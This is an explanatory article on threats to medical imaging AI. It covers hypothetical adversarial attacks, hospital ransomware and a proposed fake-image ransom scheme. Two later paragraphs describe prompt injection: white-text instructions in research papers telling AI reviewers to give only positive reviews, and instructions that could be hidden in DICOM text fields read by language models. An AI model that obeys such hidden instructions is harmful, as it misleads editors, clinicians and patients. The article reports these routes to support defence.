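In the 2019 article, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that advanced adversarial attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context". There still appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone deliberately altering images to deceive a diagnostic algorithm, in patient care or in a drug trial. Researchers writing in 2026 still describe such attacks as possibilities. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, for example, lists what an attacker would have to do, such as compromise the computers that process images or modify data as it travels between systems.

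The confirmed attacks on hospitals' diagnostic services have mostly aimed to make systems unusable. For example, two ransomware attacks disrupted hospitals without changing what an algorithm concluded from an image. The first struck all 54 acute hospitals in Ireland's public health service in 2021. AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* reports that radiology staff wrote reports by hand in triplicate and bought hard drives from electronics shops. The second, a later attack, disrupted blood testing and other laboratory services for NHS hospitals in London. One affected trust estimated that 161,560 pathology reports had reached patients' records late as of January 2026, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record.

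Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) reports that specialists who wrote new American guidelines on imaging cybersecurity consider radiology departments particularly vulnerable. An intruder who can encrypt an archive could probably also alter its scans, so the number of successful break-ins suggests that access is not the main obstacle to tampering. The main obstacle may be a lack of motive, because encrypting files brings in money quickly and altering a few scans does not.

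A ransom attack that uses altered images could change this. Renato Cuocolo, a radiologist at the University of Salerno, described one as a future threat at a European radiology congress in 2026, AuntMinnieEurope reports. The attacker inserts a small share of false images into a hospital's archive and demands payment for a list of them. The hospital can still open every file but doesn't know which are false. The attacker needs no knowledge of the hospital's algorithms, and a few proven fakes would be enough to cast doubt on the rest.

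Researchers have already manipulated AI systems for professional advantage in scientific publishing. At the same congress, Tugba Akinci D'Antonoli of University Hospital Basel described research papers that contained hidden instructions, in white text on a white background, for AI reviewers to give only a positive review. At least 17 papers from institutions around the world contained such instructions. Some researchers will therefore cheat an algorithm when it takes one sentence and no technical skill, but a noise attack on a locked pathology tool takes much more effort.

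A similar trick may work on medical image files. A speaker at the congress warned that an attacker could hide instructions in the text part of a DICOM file, where a language model would read them. The picture would not change, and a signature covering only the pixels would still be valid.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Mitra and colleagues found that the makers' public summaries for more than 65% of the AI devices they checked described either no method of assessing security risks or an inadequate one. They also cite a study of problems with such devices reported to the FDA, in which over 80% of the events involved missing or wrongly captured data. Most of these were presumably accidents, but an altered scan that caused a wrong answer could end up in the same category. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need an untouched copy of the image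 and a reason to look for it.
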